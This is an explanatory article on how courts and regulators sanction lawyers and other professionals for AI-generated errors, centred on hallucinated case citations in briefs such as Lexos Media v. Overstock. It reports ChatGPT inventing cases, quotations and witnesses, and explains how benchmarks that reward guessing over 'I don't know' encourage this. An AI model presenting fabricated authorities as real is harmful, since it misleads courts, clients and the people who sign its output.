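# How courts and professional regulators assign blame for AI-generated errors

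## Why a person answers for what an AI system writes

Lawyers, doctors, insurance reviewers and auditors use AI systems to draft briefs, suggest diagnoses, sort claims and test company accounts. These systems make errors, some hard to spot. When an error reaches a court, a patient or an investor, judges and regulators almost always hold a named professional responsible. That professional is the accountable person, the one a rule makes answerable for the work no matter who or what produced it. The accountable person has usually adopted the work through a sign-off, which may be a signature or just a click.

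Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in Santa Fe, New Mexico, represented Oscar Sandoval in the appeal of a murder conviction. Aarons fed a computer-generated transcript and other case papers to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and expected "a bulletproof summary", according to a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The resulting brief contained made-up police testimony and nonexistent witnesses. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) recounts from the court's order that Aarons admitted he had verified neither the facts nor the law before he signed and filed the brief. In September 2026 the state's Supreme Court held him in contempt, ordered him to pay $5,000, struck the brief and referred him to the Disciplinary Board, but imposed no penalty on OpenAI.

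The invented witnesses make this case unusual. Most such cases concern hallucinated citations, which are references to a case, quotation or source that an AI system invented or misattributed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how AI models handle missing legal authority, cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

### Why language models invent sources

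A language model is a program that learns what plausible text looks like by training on a very large body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces invented facts to the two stages of a model's training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but people's birthdays don't. If the training text mentions a person's birthday once or never, the model can't work it out from the rest of the text, and any of the other 364 dates is just as plausible. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a model that fits its training text well will get such facts wrong at a rate roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.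 It will rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because that date appears often.

Case citations resemble birthdays in this respect, although the proof does not deal with them specifically. A model easily reproduces their regular form (two party names, a volume, a reporter, a page), but the particular numbers can't be inferred and have to be memorized.

The second stage should teach a model to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers compete on mostly reward guessing. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. Tests usually give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. With a nine-point penalty, the same guess would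 lose six points on average, so the model would score better by answering "I don't know".

Hallucination is therefore not inevitable. As the same paper points out, a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise declines to answer would never hallucinate. A search tool makes a language model somewhat more like that program. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai statutes, found that the 13 proprietary models invented no sections, or almost none, when they had a search tool. Several small open models that rarely or never used the tool invented about a fifth of the sections they cited.

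That test checks only whether the cited section exists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also checked whether the source supports the claim. Of 5,140 citations from 15 models, 1.6% pointed to a law that does not exist and 45.2% to a real law that did not support the point. The models varied widely, and the best, GPT-5.4, cited correctly 90.3% of the time. A person who signs after confirming only that the sources exist would miss most of the errors the study found. Verifying a citation therefore requires opening the cited text and reading it.

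OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models. The trend is less encouraging for American case law. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts and found no steady decline in hallucinated citations. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. Both findings can be true because a model can improve on questions in general and still do badly on obscure citations.

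### Why the software cannot answer for itself

ChatGPT has no money, no licence and no legal personhood, so a court cannot fine it, suspend it or enter a judgment against it. One can sue the company that makes it, but the company does not sign the briefs ChatGPT writes or vouch to the court for their contents. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people and automated systems share control, accepts in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because non-human entities cannot answer to society in ways that serve justice.

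*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person who sets an AI agent to work must account for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions. Aarons had that chance every day between receiving the summary and filing the brief. But having to account for an error is a lighter burden than paying a fine, and more is required before someone can be punished under the law.

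### Sanction, discipline and malpractice liability

A professional can be blamed in three ways, which differ in who decides and what someone has to prove. The table shows the usual position in the United States.

| Route | Who decides | What someone must prove | Typical penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | The court that received the faulty work | A breach of a court rule or order, or abuse of the court's process | A fine, the other side's costs, a struck filing, loss of the case |
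| Discipline | A licensing body or a state supreme court | A breach of the profession's rules of conduct; for lawyers, most states demand clear and convincing evidence | Reprimand, suspension, loss of the licence |
| Malpractice liability | A civil court, after a client or patient sues | Work below the accepted standard, and a loss that it caused | Compensation |

Sanctions vary widely. In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a Maryland lawyer to pay $1,000 over a brief that cited several nonexistent cases, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reported. A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer who had filed false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

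One error can lead to both a court sanction and professional discipline. The Tenth Circuit also sent its order to Maryland's disciplinary authorities, who decide separately what to do about the lawyer's licence. The line between the two is sometimes unclear. Georgia's Supreme Court suspended a prosecutor from practising before it for six months after she repeatedly filed AI-generated citations to wrong or fictitious cases, as ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* describes. The penalty was a sanction because the court was punishing conduct in a case before it, but it must have felt much like discipline to the prosecutor.

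Unlike a court sanction, malpractice liability requires a loss. Sandoval's appeal continues with a public defender and new briefs, so he might struggle to show that the false brief harmed him. A judge who catches an invented case in time prevents the harm, which usually removes the basis for compensation but not for the sanction. In medicine, no judge reads a treatment plan before it takes effect, so the patient's injury may be the first sign of an error.

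### What the person knew or intended

Courts decide many AI cases by objective reasonableness, meaning they compare what a professional did with what a competent one would have done, regardless of intent. In *Dehghani v. Castro* (2025), heard in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, the lawyer Felipe Millan had hired a freelance attorney through an online service to draft a brief. He filed it without reading the cases it cited, some of which did not exist. The judge found that he had breached Rule 11, the federal rule on signed court papers. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Millan was fined $1,500 and ordered to take an hour of training and report himself to the disciplinary boards of two states. He remained responsible for checking the brief after hiring someone else to draft it, because that duty was non-delegable.

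Negligence, a failure to take the care that a competent professional would take, is judged by much the same standard, though in a malpractice suit the carelessness must also have caused a loss. In its list of New Mexico rulings on AI, the law firm Ropes & Gray quotes a court that said a lawyer's real failure was in "delegation, diligence, and response". None of those is an accusation of dishonesty, but she still paid $3,000 and had to report herself to two state bars.

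Some penalties require bad faith, which means a dishonest or improper purpose. These include several that courts impose under their inherent authority instead of a written rule. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, the judge found bad faith because two lawyers had stood by invented opinions after the other side and the court questioned whether those opinions existed. This conduct weighed more heavily than the original mistake. Courts may also refuse to credit good intentions when someone made no effort at all. JSH's *In Re Estate of Acciavatti* summarises a case in which this happened to a man who had verified none of his citations. Aarons told Reuters that his was "an honest mistake". That may well be true, and it bears on how severe the discipline should be, but it doesn't change his failure to verify.

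### The human in the loop

Institutions that adopt AI often respond to the risk of error by placing a human in the loop, which means a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems.

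A person can review an AI system's output and still fail to prevent harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) measure oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. To achieve this, the reviewer needs enough understanding to recognise an error and enough control to stop it. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

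Even a reviewer with full power may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it, and researchers have measured it in experiments. Baum and colleagues describe a related problem with long periods of monitoring, in which attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar. Polished legal prose probably makes these problems worse. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports a dog custody dispute in which two invented cases appeared in one side's filing and in the court's own order, and the opposing lawyer pointed them out only on appeal. The later readers trusted the citations because they looked like citations, perhaps with no idea that a machine was involved, so this may not be automation bias in the strict sense.

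Elish argues that, beyond the problem of inattention, human operators can take the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. She calls this a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The angle then became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot made the correct move, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane crashed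 four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although the manufacturer had known about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors. The autopilot had worked correctly under the certification rules, so only the crew could be said to have failed.

Elish does not claim that this happens everywhere. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the error, and investigators had already attributed it to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of it. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and does not address legal liability.

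Her idea fits Aarons's case rather poorly, because he had the transcript, had time and faced no emergency. It fits better where a reviewer receives finished work at the last moment or receives more than anyone could read. Courts sometimes take account of this. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware ruling that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge fined two of them but not the third, who said the brief had reached him at the last minute and accepted responsibility for it anyway.

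### Verification or nominal sign-off

Every rule that names an accountable person is based on the expectation that people will look for errors they would have to answer for. The alternative is nominal sign-off, where the person signs without doing the checking that the signature is supposed to certify. Does naming a person lead to checking or to nominal sign-off?

The many sanction cases prove that nominal sign-off happens, because lawyers have admitted to it under questioning, but they reveal little about how often. The tracker's total may be growing because more people use AI, because judges and opponents look harder, or because signers check less. The total also includes people who have no lawyer. It omits successful checks, because a lawyer who looks up a citation, finds nothing and deletes it leaves no court record. An essay on AIhub makes a similar point against Elish's account, arguing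 that people who work with AI continuously correct its errors while the system gets the credit for being reliable.

An experiment with planted errors would give better evidence of whether personal responsibility makes reviewers check the work. Researchers would tell some reviewers, but not others, that they will answer for the result by name, then count the errors each group catches. Outside the laboratory, researchers could compare error rates before and after a rule requires a named person to answer for the work, ideally alongside rates for similar professionals the rule does not cover. Records showing that a reviewer opened the underlying source would also be evidence of checking.

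Sign-off may be nominal if approvals arrive faster than anyone could read the file, or if reviewers approve faulty outputs about as often as sound ones. It may also be nominal if error rates stay the same after the rule takes effect, despite the added signatures.

Whether holding reviewers responsible makes them check AI-written work may well depend on their working conditions. A reviewer who puts her name on one brief and has a free afternoon can check it, but no penalty can make someone check several hundred files in the same time. A fair test therefore has to record how much time and access the reviewers had.

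## Five lawyers sign one brief: Lexos Media v. Overstock

Two briefs filed in the US District Court for the District of Kansas on July 7, 2025, carried the names of five lawyers. One of the five had asked ChatGPT for supporting case law, and none of them looked up what it supplied. In an order issued on February 2, 2026, in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.*, Judge Julie Robinson found that all five had broken the same rule, but she weighed each man's part in the error separately when setting penalties.

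### What a lawyer certifies by signing

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the papers that lawyers, and people without lawyers, present to federal trial courts in civil cases. Anyone who signs or files such a paper, or later argues from it, certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay. They also certify that its legal arguments are based on existing law or make a serious case for changing it, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation, and that its denials of fact have a similar basis. Anyone who cites an invented case violates the certification about existing law.

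A lawyer who signs a brief certifies its contents to the best of his knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", but does not guarantee that they are true. A lawyer who reads a case and misjudges how far it helps him has usually met this standard. If he never opens the case, he has made no inquiry, and his sincere belief in it does not matter because the test is objective reasonableness. Judge Robinson asked whether a reasonable attorney admitted to practise before her court would file such a document.

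It is harder to say how far a signer may rely on a colleague. The drafters' notes to the 1983 version of the rule listed reliance on another lawyer among the factors that could affect whether an inquiry was reasonable. In 1989, in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, the Supreme Court described the signer's duty as personal and non-delegable, and concluded that a judge could penalize only the lawyer who had signed, not his firm. A 1993 amendment left the duty non-delegable but reversed the Court's conclusion about firms, and judges must now hold a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances.

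Under Rule 11, a judge first decides whether a filing violated the rule. If it did, the judge chooses a sanction, which may be no harsher than needed to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position from repeating the violation. A lawyer's degree of blame affects only the choice of sanction. If no opponent has asked for sanctions, the judge must first order the lawyers to explain why they should not be sanctioned (an order to show cause) and cannot make them pay the other side's legal fees.

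Courts still quote *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which two lawyers stood by invented opinions. Steven Schwartz had done the research on ChatGPT, and Peter LoDuca had signed the filing without reading the cases. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He reasoned that a fake opinion is not existing law, so citing one cannot support an argument. Robinson quoted that reasoning in *Lexos*.

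### An expert's slip and eleven faulty passages

Lexos Media sued the retailer Overstock for infringing three patents on changing the image of an on-screen cursor. Lexos's technical expert, Samuel Russ, left out half of the definition of "cursor image" that both sides had agreed on. Overstock asked the court to exclude his testimony and to rule in its favour without a trial. Lexos therefore needed legal authority that a judge should not exclude an expert over such a slip.

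ChatGPT introduced many errors, and Robinson went through eleven faulty passages in the brief that defended Russ. One case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, does not exist, and the docket number in the brief belongs to a Social Security appeal that Robinson herself had presided over. Most of the other cases were real but did not contain the quotations or support the point. Lexos cited one of them to argue against exclusion, although the judge in that case had excluded both witnesses at issue. Three of the false quotations also appeared in the second brief, which opposed judgment without a trial. Checking only that each case existed would have caught *Hockett* but missed most of the other errors, much as in the test of AI models on Colombian law.

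Overstock's lawyers found the errors within about two weeks and attached a table of them to their reply. Eight days after the reply, Lexos asked permission to file a corrected brief. Nothing on the court's docket pointed to misconduct, so Robinson learned of it only months later, when she read the filings. In December 2025 she struck the brief and let Lexos refile it with the bad citations removed but not replaced. She also ordered every lawyer listed in the signature blocks to explain himself under penalty of perjury, since only the main drafter had done so.

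The docket also listed a sixth lawyer for Lexos, Eric Buether, who had led the case until he died in October 2024. More than a year later, nobody had withdrawn his name.

### Five defences and five outcomes

Robinson publicly admonished all five lawyers. The table shows what each had done with the briefs before filing and what he received beyond the admonishment.

| Lawyer | Position | What he did with the briefs | Further penalty |
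|---|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Co-counsel from another firm, main drafter | Added ChatGPT's citations without checking them | $5,000 fine; loss of permission to appear in the case; duty to report himself to state disciplinary authorities; duty to file checking procedures for his firm |
| Christopher Joe | Lead attorney and managing member of the Texas firm Buether Joe | Never looked at them | $3,000 fine; duty to file checking procedures for his firm |
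| Kenneth Kula | Senior counsel at Buether Joe | Never reviewed them | $3,000 fine |
| Michael Doell | Associate at Buether Joe | Drafted sound parts of one; made small edits to the other | None |
| David Cooper | Local counsel in Kansas | Read both in full but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine |

Seth, a patent lawyer with more than thirty years' experience, set out his ChatGPT prompts in the sworn declarations that Cooper, Joe and colleagues (2026) filed as their *Response to Show Cause Order*. He first described the expert's mistake and asked for an argument, based on federal case law, that the report should stand. For the next draft, he told ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order denying Overstock's motion, because he thought this would bring out the most relevant cases. But the prompt fixed the conclusion in advance and asked for law to support it, which encourages ChatGPT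 to invent law when there is little real law to cite.

Seth's mother and a close aunt were both dying in hospital at the time. He said that he had never used ChatGPT to find cases before, and that he had meant to check the citations but either thought he had done so or was too distracted. He asked to bear any sanction alone. Robinson accepted his grief and remorse, but she pointed out that he could have asked the court for more time or one of his several co-counsel for help. She considered it aggravating that he had used a tool he admitted he did not understand. Seth had also claimed that people wrote about 95% of the brief. Robinson answered that, apart from generic references to the standard for expert evidence, every citation in it came from ChatGPT and was faulty.

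Seth promised never again to take case law from an AI system. Robinson found that insufficient, because his violation was failing to understand the tool and check what it produced. She wanted a procedure for checking authority. Seth seems to have come to agree, since he told Law360 (*4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*, 2026) that firms should not research case law with AI unless they have strict policies on independent verification.

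Joe and Kula argued that they had nothing to do with the two briefs. Kula was handling a different motion and had left for a family holiday abroad. Joe had taken over as lead attorney after Buether's death but had not looked at either brief. Both men added that their firm bans AI platforms for drafting court papers and that they had no reason to suspect Seth of using one. Robinson answered that they did not have to sign. She also noted that neither man accepted responsibility for signing or showed remorse.

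The ban did little to help them. Joe did not explain how the firm enforced it, and it could not bind Seth, who worked elsewhere. Robinson told Joe to put real checking procedures in place and encouraged him to add training. A ban can reduce checking if lawyers take it to mean that no AI-written text will reach them, and Joe and Kula came close to saying so in their defence.

Doell had drafted parts of the second brief without AI. He added exhibit numbers to Seth's draft and corrected small errors, and he said that nobody expected him to review the substance of a senior lawyer's work. Robinson agreed that his superiors had put him in "an untenable position", but she still found a violation because a reasonable inquiry would have exposed the errors. She decided that the admonishment was enough to deter him and that the procedures she had ordered from Joe should keep him out of the same position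 in future. Of the five, Doell comes closest to Elish's idea of a person who absorbs blame for something he does not control. He had little standing to question Seth, though he could have looked up the cases as easily as anyone.

Cooper was in the case because the other four lawyers were appearing *pro hac vice*, meaning they had permission to act in one case before a court whose bar they had not joined. A court rule in Kansas requires a member of the local bar to sign such lawyers' papers and take a meaningful part in preparing the case. Cooper received the drafts on the day they were due and read them in full. No quotation or citation caught his attention, so he checked none and relied on the drafters.

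Earlier in the same lawsuit, he had noticed a visibly incomplete citation in a draft, found the case and corrected the reference. ChatGPT's citations looked complete, and he missed the errors in them despite being a careful reader with 25 years' experience before that court. He was reading for plausibility, and would have caught the errors only by verifying the citations.

Cooper argued that he had reasonably relied on two experienced patent lawyers. Robinson called this blind reliance and held that he had delegated a duty he could not delegate. She did not say that a signer must repeat all of a colleague's research, and under the earlier ruling she quoted, blind reliance only "can be" a violation. Relying on a colleague who describes how he checked the citations might therefore be acceptable. Cooper had asked nothing, and six months later he still did not know whether anyone had checked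 the brief's citations.

His fine was a third of Joe's or Kula's. He had at least read the briefs, but Robinson gave heavy weight to the fact that he acknowledged his duty, apologized and described his firm's new rules. He had also volunteered not to sponsor out-of-state lawyers in new cases for a year. In 2025, a Wyoming judge had fined the drafter of a faulty brief $3,000 and the others who signed it without review $1,000 each. Joe and Kula were fined $3,000 each for the same failure to review, and part of the difference may well reflect that they did not apologize afterward.

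### Whether a judge acting alone must find bad faith

Robinson accepted that Seth had not intended to deceive her and that the other lawyers did not know he had used ChatGPT. Those findings might have prevented sanctions in some parts of the country, because federal appeals courts disagree about what a judge must find before imposing Rule 11 sanctions that no party has requested. Robinson described the disagreement in a footnote.

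A party that seeks sanctions against another must serve its motion and then wait 21 days, during which the other side can withdraw or correct the challenged filing. A judge who acts on her own initiative need not offer that grace period, and appeals courts differ on the standard she must then apply. In 2023 the Second Circuit, whose territory includes New York, held that the judge must find bad faith if the lawyers had no opportunity to withdraw or correct the filing. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West, said in 2001 that judges should ordinarily keep such sanctions for situations "akin to a contempt of court". The Tenth Circuit, which covers Kansas, has approved the objective standard for a judge acting unprompted, though in an unpublished 2007 decision that does not bind later panels.

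The arguments for requiring bad faith are reasonable. A judge who starts the proceedings both accuses and decides, and lawyers who fear punishment without warning may stop making bold arguments. That concern is weaker when the fault is a citation that anyone can look up. Requiring bad faith would also protect the signers who checked the least, since Joe and Kula could hardly have meant to deceive the court with briefs they had never opened.

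If the law had required bad faith, Robinson's findings would probably not have supported fining the four co-signers, and perhaps not Seth either. That result would not have been certain in New York, however. Overstock's reply had alerted the whole team to the errors, so Lexos arguably had a chance to correct the brief, and it tried to do so. The judge in *Mata* sat within the Second Circuit, which is one reason his finding of bad faith mattered so much.

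### *Whiting*: a court goes beyond the written rule

Rule 11 governs trial courts. Federal appeals courts have Rule 38 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which lets them award damages and up to double costs to the winner of a frivolous appeal. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit decided that this was too little for two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, for reasons set out by Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.*

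The lawyers' client had sued the city over events at its 2022 fireworks show. Their briefs in three related appeals contained more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact. The court ordered the lawyers to supply copies of every authority cited and to say who had written the briefs, whether that person had used generative AI, and how the lawyers had checked the citations. Instead of answering, they called the order void because it lacked a judge's signature and accused the court of harassment. The court never learned whether AI had produced the citations, but it did not need to know this to punish the lawyers.

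Rule 38 requires no bad intent. Under it, an appeal can be frivolous because of the way the lawyers argue it, even if someone else could have argued it well. But the money goes to the other side, and the judges also wanted to fine the lawyers. For that they turned to the court's inherent authority, which requires bad faith or something close to it. The Sixth Circuit's test has three parts:

1. The case lacked merit, at least in part.
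2. The lawyers knew or should have known this.
3. They had an improper motive.

Bush easily found the first two, since any reasonable lawyer knows a case is meritless if its only authority does not exist. On motive, he wrote that Irion and Egli had used the court to try to force a result the law did not allow. He also counted their refusal to explain the citations against them.

The finding about motive is the weak point. Almost any invented citation could count as an attempt to get a result the law does not allow, and that reading would leave little difference between bad faith and carelessness. The lawyers' refusal to explain is much better evidence of improper purpose, and it sets them apart from Seth, who disclosed his prompts and apologized. Irion and Egli also had disciplinary records. Tennessee's Supreme Court had censured Egli in 2017 for a lack of candour. A federal trial court suspended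 Irion for five years while these appeals were being briefed.

The court fined each man $15,000. It also made them pay the other side's reasonable legal fees for all three appeals, plus double costs, and sent the opinion to the chief judge to consider discipline. Bush justified the size of the fines partly by arguing that the continuing stream of cases showed smaller fines had plainly failed. That inference is doubtful because the number of lawyers using AI is also growing.

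The Third Circuit took a different approach in *McCarthy v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration*. After learning that his research was wrong, a lawyer called the mistakes "immaterial" in a second brief and still did not read the authorities. The court held that he had violated its own rules and imposed sanctions.

### When the firm pays as well

Robinson fined no firm. Her order to show cause had gone to individual lawyers, and she reached Buether Joe only through its managing member. A New York state appeals court went further in June 2026, in *Landberg v. City of New York*, a case about a woman who tripped on a loose brick. Her lawyer, Michael Sanders, cited three cases that do not exist and misrepresented real ones. *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys' Faulty Reliance* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that when the judges asked about the citations at the hearing,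 Sanders declined a 15-minute recess to look into the matter and said he had found the cases on a legal database, in a book or in another brief. He later admitted that AI had hallucinated them.

The court ordered Sanders to pay $8,000 and his firm to pay $2,500. Loudon (2026) reports in *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* that the firm already required lawyers to review and confirm AI research personally, and that Sanders had broken this policy. The Texas firm, which had only a ban, paid nothing itself, even though the policy at Sanders's firm was sensible. Fining the firm makes sense if the aim is to make it check that its lawyers follow the policy. It makes less sense as a judgment of fault, unless the firm could reasonably have caught the error.

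Courts have not settled whether to hold a firm responsible for its lawyers' errors. A trial judge in Riverhead, New York, fined two lawyers $1,000 each and ordered their firm to pay $8,000 in fees and costs, according to Mealey's *N.Y. Justice Says AI Train Has Arrived For Lawyers* (2026). Delaware's Chancery Court fined a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger $2,500 for failing to verify a brief but chose not to penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's register of AI incidents (2026).

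The *Landberg* judges also rebuked the opposing lawyers, who had filed their own briefs without mentioning the fabrications. Although the opponents in *Lexos* reported the errors, the court took months to notice.

### Local counsel in four courts

The treatment of local counsel varies even more. Law360 reported in November 2026 that the Delaware federal judge excused local counsel over a last-minute brief but imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two lawyers. Cooper had also received his drafts on the day they were due and had apologized, but he paid $1,000. Earlier in the year, another federal judge in Delaware, Choe-Groves (2026), imposed no sanctions on a lawyer who understood the seriousness of filing AI-drafted arguments without proper review.

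In January 2026 Judge Mark Kearney of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) considered a brief that Yen-Yi Anderson, an out-of-town lawyer, and Goldin, her local counsel, had both signed. Their filings contained at least eight false citations. Kearney ordered Anderson to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service provider, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). Goldin paid nothing. He had promptly admitted the error and taken further training, according to eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026). Kearney made him send the ruling and his firm's AI policy to a local association of intellectual property lawyers, as a reminder that local counsel have their own Rule 11 duties.

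Sharion Aycock, a federal judge in Mississippi, was far harsher. She sanctioned and disqualified every lawyer on both sides of a dispute over legal fees, including local counsel, as Legal Tech Monitor reported in *A Pox on Everyone's House* (2026). All four had signed filings with invented citations, according to FindLaw. Disqualification also burdens the clients, who have to find new lawyers mid-case.

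None of these judges treated the local lawyer's signature as a formality, but they differed over how much receiving the brief late, apologizing or fixing procedures should reduce the penalty. A local lawyer who receives a brief on its due date can't predict from these rulings whether signing it unchecked would lead to no penalty, a $1,000 penalty or removal from the case.

### What five signatures added to the checking

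Before the *Lexos* briefs reached the court, the extra signatures added almost no protection against citation errors, because four of the five lawyers relied on colleagues to check. Joe and Kula left the briefs to Seth and Doell, Cooper relied on the same two men, and Doell deferred to Seth. Seth thought he might already have checked the citations, but he had not, and nobody else was going to. If each lawyer had independently had a 50% chance of checking, all five would have failed to check only about one brief in 32.

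Extra signatures may even do harm, because each one gives everyone else a reason to assume that someone competent has checked the brief. Robinson noted that local counsel's signature gives a filing "a presumption of legitimacy" with the court. One failed case cannot show how often this happens, and Cooper's earlier correction became known only because he mentioned it in his own defence.

Cooper quoted the Rule 11 certification in full in his declaration and had signed papers under it for decades, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the failure very well. This gives some reason to doubt that adding words to a signature, as Florida has done, will by itself make lawyers check their filings.

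The signatures had more effect after the error came to light. They let Robinson question five people and demand new procedures from two firms, and they gave Cooper a reason to change how he works. He swore that since those briefs he has checked every citation himself or used a Westlaw tool that compares quotations and citations with their sources. He also promised not to sign another firm's brief without a full check. Rule 11 is meant to deter lawyers in this way, but the evidence that it did so here is Cooper's word, given while he was asking the court to spare him and had just experienced the consequences of an unchecked brief.

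## Florida: from local disclosure orders to a statewide signature rule

Rule 11 already required the five lawyers in *Lexos* to look into the law they cited, but many judges have added instructions about AI. They usually do this in a standing order, which applies to every case before that judge or court. Some orders contain a disclosure rule, which requires filers to say whether they used AI. Others contain a certification rule, which requires the signer to state that the content is accurate or that someone has checked it. Florida's two largest trial courts combined both kinds of rule in January 2026. Five months later, the state's Supreme Court replaced such orders with a certification rule that covers every filing and does not mention AI.

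### The first orders, in 2023

On May 27, 2023, The New York Times reported on the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. Three days later Brantley Starr, a federal judge in the Northern District of Texas, issued the first standing order in response, according to *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (*Judicature*, 2023). Starr required everyone who appeared before him, with or without a lawyer, to file a certificate at the start of the case. The certificate had to state either that generative AI (AI that produces new text or images) would not draft any part of any filing, or that a person would check whatever it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database.

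Starr's certificate was a promise about future work, which a lawyer signed once, perhaps months before writing the brief it would apply to. Within ten days of his order, three other federal judges had asked for a statement with the filing itself, but they disagreed about what it should contain. Michael Baylson, in Pennsylvania, wanted filers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had verified every citation. Gabriel Fuentes, in Illinois, wanted them to name the tool and explain how they had used it. He asked for no new certificate because he would continue to presume under Rule 11 that filers had read the cases they cited. Stephen Vaden, at the Court of International Trade, worried mainly about lawyers giving confidential business information to a chatbot, and he wanted them to identify the AI-drafted passages.

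### What Miami-Dade asked for

In January 2026, Ariana Fajardo Orshan, chief judge of Florida's Eleventh Judicial Circuit (the state trial court for Miami-Dade County, not the federal appeals court), issued order 26-04. She complained that judges should not have to check whether cited cases exist. Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings* reports that the order required anyone who prepared a court paper with generative AI to disclose this on the face of the document. In the model statement, the signer also certified that they had "independently reviewed and verified" the facts, legal authority and citations, and accepted full responsibility for them.

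Eleven days later the chief judge in neighbouring Broward County issued a similar order, but its certificate also covered paraphrases and legal analysis that AI had drafted. Filers who broke either order risked a fine and a referral to the Florida Bar.

Both certificates depended on the filer to say whether AI had been used. Someone who used AI and did not disclose it gave no certificate, and the clerk could not distinguish that filing from one written without AI. The orders also missed errors that people make without AI, such as copying a bad citation from an old brief. David Cooper, the local counsel in *Lexos*, did not know that his colleague had used ChatGPT, so under the Miami-Dade order he could have signed the same briefs without a disclosure and believed that he had complied.

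### What the Supreme Court changed

On May 28, 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rule on signatures in *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*. Anyone who signs a filing represents that they have read it, that to the best of their knowledge there are good grounds to support it, and that they are not filing it to cause delay. The amendment added a fourth representation, that the legal authorities in the document "exist and are accurately cited".

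| | Miami-Dade order 26-04 | Rule 2.515(d)(2) as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Filings covered | Those prepared with generative AI | All |
| People covered | Lawyers and people without lawyers | Lawyers and people without lawyers |
| Disclosure of AI use | Required | Not required |
| Statement about legal authorities | The signer has reviewed and verified them | They exist and are accurately cited |
| Statement about facts | The signer has reviewed and verified them | Good grounds support the document, to the best of the signer's knowledge |

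The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi (2026) describes the amendment as extending the signer's certification from lawyers to people who represent themselves. That may be true of the state rule, but the extension changed nothing in Miami-Dade, where the local order already bound both groups.

The bigger change is that the new clause makes the signer vouch for the citations themselves, whereas the Miami-Dade statement described the work the signer had done. If a lawyer checks twenty citations and overlooks a false one, her Miami-Dade certificate would have been honest and arguably true, but her representation under the state rule is wrong. A lawyer who checks nothing, but whose citations happen to be correct, would have made a false statement in Miami-Dade yet satisfies the new clause.

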